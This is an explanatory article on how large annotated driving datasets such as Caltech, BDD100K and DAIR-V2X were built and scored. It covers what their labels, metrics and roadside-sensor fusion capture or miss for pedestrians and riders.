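# Large annotated driving datasets such as BDD100K and DAIR-V2X: what they cover and what they leave out for pedestrian perception

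## What is an annotated driving dataset, and how does a pedestrian detector learn from it?

An annotated driving dataset is a collection of road recordings in which people have marked the objects that a computer model should learn to find. The recordings come from cameras and often also from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Each mark, called an annotation or label, records what an object is and where it is. Companies and universities train perception software on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. For example, BDD100K holds 100,000 dashcam videos from the United States, and DAIR-V2X pairs recordings from vehicles with recordings from roadside sensors in Beijing.

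Traffic engineers use the term vulnerable road user for a person on the road without a vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist, wheelchair user or motorcyclist. Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year. Pedestrians make up 23% of the dead and cyclists 6%, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026). Vulnerable road users as a whole make up more than half, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025). The subgroups have no settled definition. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adopts a US Department of Transportation scheme that separates children, adults and older people, and gives wheelchair users and scooter riders their own classes. Driving datasets tend to use much coarser categories. BDD100K has ten box categories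 for everything on the road, including cars and traffic lights.

### From the road to the label

Although the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset dates from 2009, it is a useful example because its makers documented their work closely and later projects copied much of it. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues describe in *Pedestrian Detection* how they mounted a camera on a car and had a driver from outside the research team drive normally through parts of Los Angeles with many pedestrians. They recorded about ten hours of video, or roughly a million frames.

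The team left most of those frames unlabelled, selecting 137 segments of about a minute each for labelling, 250,000 frames in all. BDD100K's image tasks use a smaller share of the footage, with annotators labelling one frame from each 40-second video. CROWD, a 2026 collection of dashcam footage from YouTube, deliberately excludes crashes and near misses to focus on ordinary driving. Anything left out at this stage is unavailable to every model later trained on the dataset.

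Next an annotator draws a bounding box, which is a rectangle around an object, or a cuboid in 3D data. The Caltech annotators boxed a pedestrian in at least two frames, software filled in the frames between, and the annotator corrected the result until it looked right. For a partly hidden person, they drew one box around the visible part and another around the whole body, guessing where the hidden part was. Comparing the two areas gives the share of the person that is occluded, or hidden. Annotators drew a single box around a group too dense to separate and labeled doubtful cases "Person?".

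A dataset's creators must even choose the shape of the box, because a walking person's outline widens and narrows from frame to frame as the arms and legs swing. For the CityPersons dataset (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software added a box 0.41 times as wide as it was tall. Annotators also searched each image for mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and marked those areas to exclude them from scoring.

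Labelling and checking the 2.3 hours of selected Caltech video took about 400 hours of labour, or roughly 170 for each hour of driving. Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) still describe annotation as labour-intensive in *All You Need for Object Detection*, and add that recordings seldom capture critical events such as a pedestrian crossing in poor light.

Quality checks vary considerably between projects. The CityPersons tool showed annotators one already-outlined person at a time, which made it harder to skip somebody in a crowd. For CROWD, one author periodically re-watched a random sample of the segments colleagues had added in the previous two weeks, though the team did not log how many early errors this caught. Some labels remain doubtful even after checking. In the hardest category of KITTI, a German benchmark from 2012, human viewers could not recognise about 2% of the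 labelled objects, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the benchmark's official page.

Finally, the makers divide the data into three sets. A model learns from the training set, its developers compare versions on the validation set, and the test set is used for the final score. BDD100K has 70,000 videos for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Near-identical frames have to stay in the same set, since a model trained on one frame and tested on the next would score well by memory alone. Dollár and colleagues therefore split Caltech by filming session, using six for training and five for testing.

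### What the detector learns from the boxes

A detector is usually a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. During training, software compares these boxes with the human annotators' boxes, computes an error, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it. It repeats this over many thousands of images. Image areas inside the pedestrian boxes serve as examples of pedestrians, and areas outside any box serve as examples of background.

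The detector is therefore trained to treat a person the annotators did not box as empty street. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele measured a mild version of this effect on Caltech with Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. When they stopped the training software from treating unclear areas and unseparated crowds as background, the share of pedestrians missed fell by 1.33 percentage points. This small gain concerns only ambiguous areas, so it does not measure the harm from leaving a whole category of people unlabelled.

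Researchers say a dataset has a coverage gap when some kind of person, condition, place or event that the model will encounter is rare, unlabelled or absent in the data. A detector may still work in those cases, and if it fails, the gap may not be the cause. For example, a small, dark, half-hidden figure can be hard to detect however many examples the training set contains.

### How the scoring works

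Scoring starts with a rule for when a detection counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detected box and the human box share, divided by the total area they cover together:

IoU = shared area ÷ combined area

A typical pedestrian box in Caltech is 40 pixels wide and 80 tall. If the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to one side, the two share 2,400 square pixels out of a combined 4,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At 20 pixels to one side, it drops to 0.33. Caltech requires more than 0.5, so only the first detection counts as a match. The second produces two errors, a missed person and a false alarm. Each human-drawn box can match only one detection, and the scoring software matches the most confident detections first.

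Now suppose annotators have labelled ten pedestrians, and a detector finds eight of them and also raises two false alarms.

- Miss rate, the share of labelled people not found: 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.
- Recall, the share found: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%.
- Precision, the share of detections that are real people: 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80%.

These figures hold for one confidence threshold. At a lower threshold, the detector usually finds more people but also raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1). In the example, if the two false alarms have the lowest confidence of the ten detections, precision stays at 100% until recall reaches 80%, and AP is 80. If they have the highest confidence, AP is 64 by the usual method of calculation, even though the detector found the same eight people.

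Pedestrian researchers often report the log-average miss rate instead, which averages the miss rate at nine false-alarm rates, from one per hundred images to one per image. Dollár and colleagues preferred to plot miss rate against false alarms per image for driving because the number of false alarms a car can tolerate doesn't depend on how many people are on the street.

Papers on general object detection tend to lead with mean average precision, the plain average of AP over all classes, which can be high even when the result for pedestrians is poor. On KITTI's ranking, a method called GraphAlign scores 94.87 on cars and 48.47 on pedestrians at the moderate difficulty level. The average of the two is about 72, far from either score. The overlap rule does not explain the gap, because it is looser for pedestrians (an IoU of 0.5) than for cars (0.7). With more classes, each one affects the mean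 less. Over ten categories, a fall of 30 points in pedestrian AP lowers the mean by only 3. Scoring each slice separately avoids this problem, where a slice is a defined part of the dataset, such as pedestrians at night.

### Which pedestrians count

Even a score for pedestrians alone excludes many of them. Benchmarks set a minimum box height because annotators struggle with very small figures. Caltech never scores boxes under 20 pixels tall. KITTI's minimum is 40 pixels at the easy level and 25 at the moderate and hard levels.

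The most important convention in this literature is to score detectors on the "reasonable" subset, which covers pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% occluded. The scoring software marks everyone else as "ignore", so finding or missing them doesn't affect a detector's score. In the example, if three of the ten pedestrians are more than 35% hidden behind parked cars, and both missed people are among those three, the reasonable miss rate is zero.

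With Caltech's camera, the distance in metres to an adult 1.8 metres tall is roughly 1,800 divided by the person's height in pixels. Such an adult therefore falls below the 50-pixel cutoff beyond about 36 metres, which a car covers in 2.4 seconds at 55 km/h. A child of 1.2 metres falls below it beyond about 24 metres. Sharper cameras increase these distances. The median labelled box in Caltech is 48 pixels tall, so the height cutoff alone excludes more than half of the boxes. Many of the excluded people are between 30 and 50 pixels tall, within the range that Dollár and colleagues consider essential for driving.

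The reasonable subset leaves out a similar share of CityPersons. The 500 validation images contain 3,938 labelled people, including riders and seated people, and *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) counts 1,579 of them in the reasonable subset. Another 733 fall into a "heavy occlusion" subset, with between 20% and 65% of the body visible. In Caltech's test set that subset has only 273 people, so one extra miss raises the raw miss rate by more than a third of a percentage point. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele also applied the convention in training, using only the reasonable pedestrians to train the detectors in their baseline experiments on CityPersons.

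### From Caltech to the datasets of 2026

Caltech and KITTI were each recorded in one city in one season and average about one person per image. Models trained on such narrow data are more likely to face domain shift, a difference between their training data and the data they process in use, which tends to lower accuracy. Cityscapes covered 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and CityPersons added boxes for 35,016 people in 5,000 of its images, about seven per image. BDD100K (2018) used dashcam videos from tens of thousands of ordinary drivers. nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, both from 2019, returned to small fleets of specially equipped cars, which recorded 20-second scenes with several cameras and lidar. DAIR-V2X (2022) was the first of several real-world datasets for cooperative perception, meaning detection that combines data from a car with data from other cars or roadside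 sensors.

The newest datasets are far larger, at least in hours. Most of the figures below come from a comparison by Alam and colleagues, who often had to calculate the hours by multiplying the number of clips by their length.

| Dataset | Released | Where | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 2009 | Los Angeles | 10 |
| KITTI (raw recordings) | 2012 | Karlsruhe | 6 |
| BDD100K | 2018 | United States | 1,111 |
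| nuScenes | 2019 | Boston, Singapore | 5.6 |
| Waymo Open (perception) | 2019 | Three US areas | 11.3 |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV | 2025 | 25 countries | 1,727 |
| NATIX | In stages | 28 countries | about 5,500 |
| CROWD | 2026 | 238 countries and territories | 36,204 |

A dataset with more hours of driving does not necessarily have more labels. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, counted 9.9 million 2D boxes in Waymo's data and 4.2 million in their own tracking set, although BDD100K has about a hundred times as much footage. *PAVE* (2025) offers over 140 hours from both human-driven and self-driving cars, with 2D boxes for pedestrians in every frame. NVIDIA supplies camera and lidar data for 310,895 clips, but the annotations are machine-generated, according to a summary in TrustThink's *Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles*. When *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026)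 appeared in August, the mapping company NATIX had made only 100 of its hours public, and its first target was more than 2,000. In September 2026, the self-driving company Motional (2026) released nuReasoning, which concentrates on rare situations and the reasoning they require. The German research centre FZI released a dataset the same month that is open to both commercial and academic use (*Einfach bessere Daten*, 2026).

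CROWD is by far the largest of these datasets, and its boxes come from an existing detector, YOLOv11x. Alam and colleagues warn users not to treat the boxes as ground truth. The warning matters for pedestrian coverage because anyone YOLOv11x failed to detect has no box, and counting the boxes will not reveal these omissions.

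## How was BDD100K made, and how well does it cover people?

Yu and colleagues, a group based mainly at UC Berkeley, built BDD100K from dashcam recordings that tens of thousands of drivers had uploaded through the company Nexar. The dataset contains 100,000 clips from more than 50,000 rides, mostly in populous parts of the United States such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Each clip lasts about 40 seconds, at 720p resolution and 30 frames a second, and comes with GPS and motion-sensor readings that trace the car's path.

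BDD100K's footage came from thousands of drivers with cameras mounted in their own cars. They were already out on city streets, residential roads and highways, at night about as often as by day, so the footage is unusually varied. A research team with one or two cars can cover a few cities in a season. However, dashcams record only images, so BDD100K has no lidar or 3D boxes, and its labels do not include how far away a person was. With so many different cars, no single formula like Caltech's is likely to convert a person's height in pixels into distance.

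### What the annotators marked

In every clip, annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second, out of about 1,200 frames, regardless of what was happening in the street. This avoids a bias towards eventful moments, but a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at second 25 has no box unless the clip also belongs to the much smaller tracking set.

The annotators drew boxes in ten categories, which the software library Vis4D lists as pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. They noted whether each object was occluded or truncated, meaning cut off by the edge of the image. They also traced the lane markings and outlined the drivable area, which is the car's own lane plus any lane it could have moved into. Each frame has tags for weather, type of scene and time of day. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object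 Detection*, count 1.29 million boxes in the training set and estimate about 2,500 hours of work for the boxes alone, at seven seconds each.

Labels that take more work cover fewer images. Annotators took one frame from each of 10,000 randomly chosen clips and assigned its pixels to classes such as road, sky or person (semantic segmentation). In 2,000 clips, they followed each object through the video and drew boxes five times a second, which gives about 200 labelled frames per clip. In 90 clips, they also traced the objects' outlines from frame to frame.

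| Label set | Size | What annotators marked | People in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100,000 single frames | Boxes, lanes, drivable area | 86,047 persons (training set) |
| Segmentation | 10,000 single frames | A class for each pixel | A few hundred riders |
| Tracking | 2,000 clips | Boxes that follow each object | 24,000 pedestrians and 1,000 riders (training and validation) |
| Tracking with segmentation | 90 clips | Outlines that follow each object | 1,800 pedestrians and 31 riders (training and validation) |

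Only two of the ten box categories are for people. Neither records age or mobility aids, so the labels can't be used to count children or wheelchair users. The tracking data also has an "other person" class, but TrackEval, a program for scoring trackers, lists it as a distractor and does not score it. Pose labels, which mark the positions of a person's joints, were not among the original ten tasks, but the download guide *Prepare Datasets* now lists them as a separate set of annotations.

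### Counting the people

When Yu and colleagues announced BDD100K in 2018, they recommended it for pedestrian detection because it contained more pedestrians than earlier specialised datasets. Its training set has 86,047 persons, compared with 19,654 in the CityPersons training set, 6,336 in KITTI's and 1,273 in Caltech's. But those persons are spread over 70,000 images, an average of 1.2 per image, while CityPersons averages 7.0 across fewer than 3,000 images.

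Both numbers affect what a detector can learn. A high total means many different bodies, clothes and backgrounds to learn from, and few people are likely to appear twice because each frame comes from a different clip. The density affects how often people stand in front of one another, and images with only one pedestrian can't help a detector learn to separate two who overlap.

Yu and colleagues attribute the low density to scenes outside cities, such as highways. That is plausible, but they give no person counts by type of scene. They did train one detector on 30,000 city images and another on 30,000 non-city images, then test both on non-city images. The city-trained detector reached an AP of 26.5, compared with 24.3 for the other, probably because city images contain more objects to learn from. These scores average all the categories, so they don't isolate the effect on pedestrians.

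The tracking set has more person boxes than the single frames but shows fewer different people. Its training and validation clips contain 440,000 person boxes, 23,000 rider boxes and 2.6 million car boxes, or roughly six car boxes for every person box and 113 for every rider box. Many of the person boxes show the same person again a fifth of a second later. The 440,000 boxes belong to about 24,000 people, with an average of 18 boxes each, equivalent to less than four seconds of video. The single frames show more than three times as many different people with a fifth as many person boxes.

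This variety improved detection. When Yu and colleagues trained a tracking model on the 278,000 labelled tracking frames alone, its detection AP was 28.1. Adding the 70,000 single frames raised it to 30.7. Both figures are averages over categories.

Annotators marked about 58% of the person boxes in the tracking set (253,000) as occluded, or partly hidden, compared with 65% of car boxes and 78% of rider boxes. The label is only yes or no, so a pedestrian with one foot behind a bollard gets the same label as one with only their head visible above a parked van. Researchers therefore cannot use these labels to select the "reasonable" subset, which limits occlusion to 35%. An AP on BDD100K and a miss rate on CityPersons may be measured on quite different groups of pedestrians.

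Riders are scarce in all four label sets, especially the most detailed one. Its 70 training and validation clips with tracked outlines contain 894 rider outlines but only 31 different riders. Any score for riders on the ten validation clips is therefore based on a handful of people.

### Sharing one network between the road and the people on it

A self-driving system has to find people, lanes and free road space in the same image. Running a separate neural network for each task takes a lot of computing power, so engineers often train one network to do them all, which is called multitask learning. The tasks share the first part of the network, and each has its own small output branch. Training adjusts the shared part to reduce the errors of all the tasks together. What the network learns about images from one task can help with another, but an adjustment that improves one task can also make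 another worse.

BDD100K suits this research because it has many kinds of label. In the 2020 version of their paper, Yu and colleagues trained a segmentation model on the 7,000 training images with pixel labels. They then trained it jointly with detection on 70,000 images and, in a separate run, with lane and drivable-area labels, also on 70,000 images. They scored each class by IoU, calculated here from labelled pixels instead of boxes.

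| Training labels | Road | Sidewalk | Person | Rider | Bicycle | Car | Mean of 19 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 94.3 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 22.1 | 49.9 | 90.2 | 56.9 |
| With detection | 94.3 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 28.1 | 48.9 | 90.8 | 58.3 |
| With lanes and drivable area | 94.8 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 7.1 | 27.5 | 89.9 | 53.3 |

Trained on segmentation labels alone, the model was far worse on riders than on cars. The segmentation set contains almost 60,000 cars and only a few hundred riders. Adding detection labels, which include many more riders but only as boxes, raised the rider score by six points. Adding lane and drivable-area labels raised the road and sidewalk scores slightly and hardly changed the car score, but the rider score fell by two thirds and the bicycle score by almost half. The rider loss alone lowers the 19-class mean by only 0.8 points.

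Both additions brought in 70,000 images, so the amount of extra data does not explain the difference. The kind of label probably does, because detection labels include people, whereas lane and drivable-area labels describe only the road. Training probably devoted more of the shared network to road surfaces, and a class with so few examples produced too little error to counter that shift. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

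Still, IoU counts pixels rather than people, so a rider IoU of 7.1 does not mean that the model missed 93% of riders. A person 200 pixels tall covers about 25 times the area of one 40 pixels tall, so nearby people dominate the score. The model may also have labelled some riders as "person", which would lower the rider score even though a car could still react to a person in the road. The sample is also small, with only a few dozen riders in the 1,000 validation images if riders are spread evenly through the segmentation set. The paper gives one result per setting, without repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance.

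The experiment also doesn't show whether road tasks and people tasks inherently conflict. None of the three runs combined all the labels, so adding detection boxes might have offset the loss. Elsewhere in the paper, joint training helped most where labels were scarce. Training with drivable areas raised the lane-marking score from 45.4 to 50.4 with 10,000 images, but made almost no difference with 70,000. On the small set of tracked outlines, adding the detection, tracking and segmentation data raised segmentation AP from 13.0 to 23.3.

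*Video Task Decathlon* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence on this question three years later, from a team that again included Fisher Yu. The team trained one network on ten BDD100K tasks. Compared with separate networks, simply training on all the tasks together reduced the mean IoU for segmentation from 59.7 to 45.1 and the AP for human pose from 37.0 to 29.6. The score for box detection rose slightly, from 32.3 to 32.7.

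The team then changed the training. They first trained the detection and tracking parts, then added the other tasks. Next, they used the separate segmentation and pose networks to generate labels, known as pseudo-labels, for images without human ones. Finally, they froze the shared part and tuned each output branch on its own data. In a version of the network with added connections between tasks, segmentation scored 63.8 and pose 39.7, both higher than the separate networks' scores.

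Most of the recovery came from pseudo-labels. When Huang and colleagues added them, the segmentation score rose from 42.0 to 63.2 and the pose score from 31.1 to 39.0. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from a shortage of labels, and that one network can handle both roads and people. The connections between tasks also helped, since without them pose reached only 35.0, below the separate network. A shortage of labels is therefore a plausible explanation for the 2020 collapse in rider results, but the segmentation score can't confirm this because it is a mean over classes.

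### What newer results say about people and riders

The 2020 scores are baselines from older networks. By 2023, the strongest specialised segmentation model in Huang and colleagues' comparison had a mean IoU of 67.5, more than ten points above the original 56.9. Newer models do not always score higher. In *AD-SAM*, Patel, Camarena and colleagues (2025) adapted a large general-purpose segmentation model to driving and reached 64.7, five points above an older network that they trained under the same conditions. In *Backbone Matters*, Rassekh (2026) trained 52 combinations of standard network parts. Only two beat 56.9, and the better one reached 62.6. These comparisons are approximate because data splits and scoring differ.

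Rassekh reports no scores for individual classes, so these averages do not show whether riders have benefited. In the same study, 40 of 46 models labelled between 78% and 86% of pixels correctly, yet none of the 46 had a mean IoU above 44.3. Road and sky fill most of the image, so a model can label most pixels correctly while failing on small, rare classes.

Some multitask research leaves people out of its detection scores. *RMT-PPAD* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that detects objects, drivable areas and lanes in real time, and compares it with five earlier models on BDD100K. The detection task covers a single class, "vehicle", made up of cars, buses, trucks and trains. The network's AP of 84.9 is the best of the six, but it does not measure pedestrian detection. In a smaller test on 10,000 training images, plain joint training lowered vehicle AP from 77.5 to 76.9, and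 a module for separating the tasks raised it to 78.3. The test did not measure whether detection of people suffers a similar or worse trade-off. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) instead merges persons and riders into one class, which gives a larger sample but allows good results on pedestrians to hide poor ones on cyclists.

Griffin and colleagues trained YOLO11n, a small and fast detector, from scratch on BDD100K's human labels and reported results for each class separately. On the validation set, requiring an IoU above 0.5, its AP was 73.9 for cars, 51.1 for persons and 31.3 for riders. A larger or pretrained model would probably do better, but the ranking of the classes resembles the one from 2020.

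Rarity does not fully explain that ranking. Persons outnumber both trucks and buses in the training set, yet the detector scored higher on trucks (55.6) and buses (52.8), probably partly because they are larger. Riders are both rare and small, and these results don't show how much each factor affects their score.

In another part of the same study, Griffin and colleagues kept the images and the detector but replaced the human labels with boxes from three existing models that find objects from a text prompt. Given the class name "rider", some of these models produced no rider boxes at any confidence threshold. Detectors trained on labels from two of the three models had a rider AP of zero in every setting reported, and labels from the third gave at most 4.4, compared with 31.3 for human labels. Person AP fell much less, from 51.1 with human labels to 42.7 with the best automatic labels.

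The change in labels is fairly clearly the cause, because the riders were still in the pictures. The other automatic labels were also worse than the human ones, but that cannot explain a fall to zero in a single class. Griffin and colleagues suggest a more descriptive prompt could recover the missing boxes. As with the segmentation scores, a detector with a rider AP of zero may still have detected some riders but classified them as pedestrians.

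## How was DAIR-V2X made, and what does a roadside sensor add?

BDD100K shows each street from a single dashcam, so its annotators could label only the people visible to that camera. DAIR-V2X adds a second viewpoint from a lidar and a camera on a roadside pole, which recorded at the same time as the sensors on the car. The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua University released the dataset in February 2022 with Baidu and other partners in Beijing. "V2X" stands for "vehicle-to-everything", the exchange of data between a car and its surroundings.

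### Why a pole can see someone the car cannot

Cameras and lidar need a clear straight line to whatever they detect. Suppose a car's roof sensor is 2 metres above the road and a van 2.5 metres tall is parked ahead. Any line from the sensor that clears the van's roof keeps rising, so it passes over the head of anyone directly beyond the van.

A sensor 6 metres up a pole and 15 metres from the van looks down over its roof. The van completely hides a 1.7-metre adult directly behind it only within about 3.4 metres, and a 1.2-metre child only within about 5.6 metres. But people who step out between parked vehicles often stand closer than that, so height alone may not help. The pole's position also matters, because a sensor across the junction may have a direct view into the gap that the van hides from the car.

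*DAIR-V2X* (Haibao Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the benefit with a scene in which roadside detections fill the car's blind spot and extend its range. The paper does not count the pedestrians detected only by the roadside sensors, so it supports the argument with geometry and an example rather than a measurement.

### Sensors and scenes

The recordings come from 28 intersections in an area of Beijing set aside for testing automated driving. Each intersection has four pairs of lidar and camera, but the dataset uses only one. The roadside lidar has 300 beams and a range of up to 280 metres. It covers 100 degrees horizontally, so it can't detect pedestrians at the intersection who are outside that angle.

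The car's lidar covers 360 degrees but has only 40 beams, so it tends to return fewer points from a distant person. The car's one camera faces forward, with a horizontal view of 128 degrees according to *VIC 3D Object Detection*, Tsinghua AIR's official guide to the dataset.

The team drove the car through the intersections, then picked 100 "representative" 20-second scenes by hand. These form the cooperative part of the dataset, DAIR-V2X-C. Two other parts contain recordings from only the car or only the roadside sensors.

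| Part | Source | Frames | 3D boxes | Boxes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (cooperative) | 100 scenes recorded by car and pole together | 39,000 | 464,000 | 12 |
| V (vehicle) | About 350 one-minute segments from the car | 22,000 | 239,000 | 11 |
| I (infrastructure) | About 150 segments from the pole | 10,000 | 493,000 | 49 |

DAIR-V2X contains 71,254 lidar frames and the same number of camera images. An early project page, Tsinghua AIR's *About DAIR-V2X* (2021), gives 72,890, and the difference appears to be entirely in part C.

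The roadside frames in part I average more than four times as many boxes as the car's frames in part V. The elevated view probably contributes, but the choice of scenes must too, because nearly half the frames in part C also come from poles and that part averages only 12 boxes per frame.

Part C covers 33 minutes of traffic, sampled ten times a second. A pedestrian who waits 20 seconds at a crossing can appear in 200 consecutive frames, whereas every labelled frame in BDD100K's detection set comes from a different clip. The scenes in Part C were selected by hand, so their pedestrian counts are not an estimate of how many pedestrians a car would meet in ordinary Beijing traffic.

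Annotators labelled ten object classes, including pedestrians and several kinds of cyclist and vehicle. They recorded three levels of occlusion (fully visible, partly hidden and largely hidden), which gives more detail than BDD100K's yes or no. The official guide also lists a "PedestrianIgnore" label for people who cover less than 15 by 15 pixels or are more than four-fifths hidden. From the car's viewpoint, many of the people a roadside sensor is meant to reveal would get this label or none.

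### Merging two sets of labels

Annotators first labelled the car's frames and the pole's frames separately. The team then combined them in four steps:

1. They paired car and roadside frames captured less than 10 milliseconds apart, later widening the limit to 30 milliseconds to obtain more pairs.
2. Software converted the roadside boxes into the car's coordinates, so that both sets of boxes described positions relative to the car.
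3. For each roadside box, the software looked for a box of the same class at the same place in the car's labels. If it found none, it added the roadside box.
4. People checked the combined labels and corrected them.

This produced about 9,300 pairs of frames with cooperative labels. The time limit matters more for vehicles than for pedestrians, because in 30 milliseconds a car at 50 km/h travels 42 centimetres, while a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 4 centimetres. Small errors in the measured positions of the sensors can also separate two boxes that belong to the same person. The third step would then produce a duplicate, which the manual check would have to catch.

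The resulting ground truth, meaning the set of labels that counts as correct for scoring, is the union of the two views:

GT = GT(car) ∪ GT(roadside)

Suppose ten pedestrians are near a junction. Annotators label six of them in the car's data and seven in the roadside data, with four appearing in both, so the combined labels cover nine people. A detector that uses only the car's sensors loses points for the three people it could not have detected, so the benchmark can measure the value of the roadside data.

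The tenth person, whom neither sensor saw, is still missing from the labels. This might be a child between two tall vehicles, or someone hidden from the car and outside the pole's 100-degree view. A detector that finds the other nine has a recall of 100%, and if it also found the tenth, the scoring software would count that as a false alarm. Cooperative labels therefore include more of the hidden pedestrians, but they can't be used to measure how many are still missing.

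According to *DI-V2X* (2023), a paper on cooperative detection, DAIR-V2X's original 3D labels cover only the camera's field of view, although the car's lidar scans in every direction. Researchers have since used a completed set of labels that covers all directions. The original benchmark scores detections within a rectangle that extends 100 metres ahead of the car and about 39 metres to each side, so people behind the car don't affect the result.

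### Early fusion, late fusion and the cost of sending data

A car can combine roadside data with its own at several stages. In late fusion, the car and the roadside unit each run a detector, and the roadside unit sends only the boxes it detects. Each box has three numbers for position, three for size and one for direction. Software in the car converts the boxes to the car's coordinates and merges those that seem to show the same object. This requires sending little data, but the car never receives the roadside sensor data behind a weak detection. If each lidar returns only a few points from a pedestrian, both detectors may miss that person.

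In early fusion, the pole sends its raw point cloud to the car, where a single detector processes it together with the car's own points. Combined, the two sparse sets of points may be enough to recognise a person. This requires sending about 1.4 megabytes per frame, roughly 4,000 times as much as late fusion.

Yu, Luo and colleagues compared the options using PointPillars, a standard lidar detector, and required an IoU of 0.5.

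| Lidar data used | Overall AP | AP at 50–100 m | Bytes sent per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car only | 31.3 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Roadside only | 17.6 | 9.2 | 336 |
| Both, late fusion | 41.9 | 18.8 | 336 |
| Both, early fusion | 50.0 | 33.1 | 1,382,276 |

The roadside lidar alone scores lower than the car's lidar, but combining the two raises the car's score by 10.6 points with late fusion and 18.7 with early fusion. Early fusion adds the most points at 30 to 50 metres, where AP rises from 25.6 to 60.4. At 50 to 100 metres it adds fewer points, but AP rises to more than two and a half times the car's own score.

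These are baselines from 2022, and better training has since reduced the difference. The project's code page, AIR-THU's *DAIR-V2X and OpenDAIRV2X*, lists later results for the same detector of 48.1 for the car alone, 56.1 with late fusion and 62.6 with early fusion, which are gains of about 8 and 14.5 points. Some of the original benefit may have come from the roadside data making up for a weak detector in the car.

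Delay is the other practical problem, because objects have moved by the time a roadside message about them arrives. Yu, Luo and colleagues simulated the delay by replacing each roadside frame with an earlier one. With late fusion, AP fell from 41.9 to 40.2 when the data was one frame old (about 100 milliseconds) and to 35.3 when it was two frames old. With early fusion, a one-frame delay lowered AP from 50.0 to 47.5.

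To correct for delay in the roadside data, Time Compensation Late Fusion estimates each object's speed from two successive roadside frames and shifts its box to where the object should be now. A small neural network estimates the speed of vehicles that the method cannot match between frames. The method recovered only 1.4 of the 6.6 points lost to the two-frame delay.

A pedestrian's low speed helps somewhat, because in 200 milliseconds a person walks about 28 centimetres, while a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres. But a pedestrian's box is also much smaller. If it is 60 centimetres long in the direction of walking, a 28-centimetre shift cuts the IoU to 0.36, below a threshold of 0.5.

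### V2X-Seq and intermediate fusion

The original DAIR-V2X labels treat each frame separately, so they do not record when pedestrians in different frames are the same person. *V2X-Seq* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds this information to 95 of the scenes, which contain more than 15,000 frames. Each object other than a traffic cone has one identity number throughout the sequence. A pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a bus and then reappears keeps the same number, so the data is useful for testing whether a model can keep track of someone who is temporarily hidden.

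The team also improved how it merged labels. It used each object's roadside track to estimate where the object was at the exact time of the car's frame, rather than relying on frames that happened to coincide. Software matched objects across the two views by comparing their paths as well as their positions, and people refined the matches.

The second part of V2X-Seq is for predicting movement and uses 336 hours of driving and 336 hours of roadside recording from the same 28 intersections. It provides 10-second tracks, maps and traffic-light states. About 50,000 of its 210,000 scenarios combine both viewpoints. This part covers far more recording time than the 33 minutes in part C, but the team merged the tracks from the two viewpoints automatically, without manual refinement.

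In their tracking experiments, Yu, Yang and colleagues tested intermediate fusion, in which the pole sends features, the values a neural network computes before it produces its detections. Features preserve more information than bounding boxes and take less space than raw points. The pole sent about 3.3 kilobytes a second for late fusion, 620 kilobytes for intermediate fusion and 13 megabytes for early fusion.

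Tracking accuracy penalises missed objects, false alarms and mixed-up identities. Without delay, it rose from 39.3 for the car alone to 53.2, 54.8 and 56.0 respectively. Late fusion achieved most of the gain with a tiny fraction of the data. With a 200-millisecond delay, simple intermediate fusion fell to 48.4, below late fusion at 50.3.

The team's own method, FF-Tracking, also sends an estimate of how the features are changing:

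future features = current features + delay × rate of change

This roughly doubles the data sent, but it kept tracking accuracy at 52.3, the best result at that delay.

None of these gains was measured separately for pedestrians. The cooperative detection table in the DAIR-V2X paper breaks scores down by distance but gives no separate pedestrian score. The V2X-Seq tracking benchmark covers only cars, vans, buses and trucks. The labels include pedestrians, but the headline results do not show whether the roadside sensor helps a car detect them.

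### How the 2022 models scored on pedestrians

The DAIR-V2X paper scores pedestrians separately on parts V and I, where each model uses only vehicle data or only roadside data. The ranges below cover the easy, moderate and hard difficulty levels, which follow KITTI's approach.

| Model | Sensors | Pedestrian AP, car (V) | Pedestrian AP, roadside (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImvoxelNet | Camera | 4.5 | 6.7–6.8 |
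| PointPillars | Lidar | 22.4–33.4 | 37.2–38.5 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 38.8–43.5 | 52.5–55.2 |
| MVXNet | Lidar and camera | 42.5–47.7 | 54.4–55.8 |

The benchmark requires an IoU of only 0.25 for pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 0.5 for vehicles. If a person's box is 60 centimetres long, the predicted box can be misplaced by 36 centimetres along its length instead of 20, provided it is otherwise correct. Even so, on the car's data MVXNet scored far lower for pedestrians than for vehicles, for which its AP ranged from 59.3 to 69.9.

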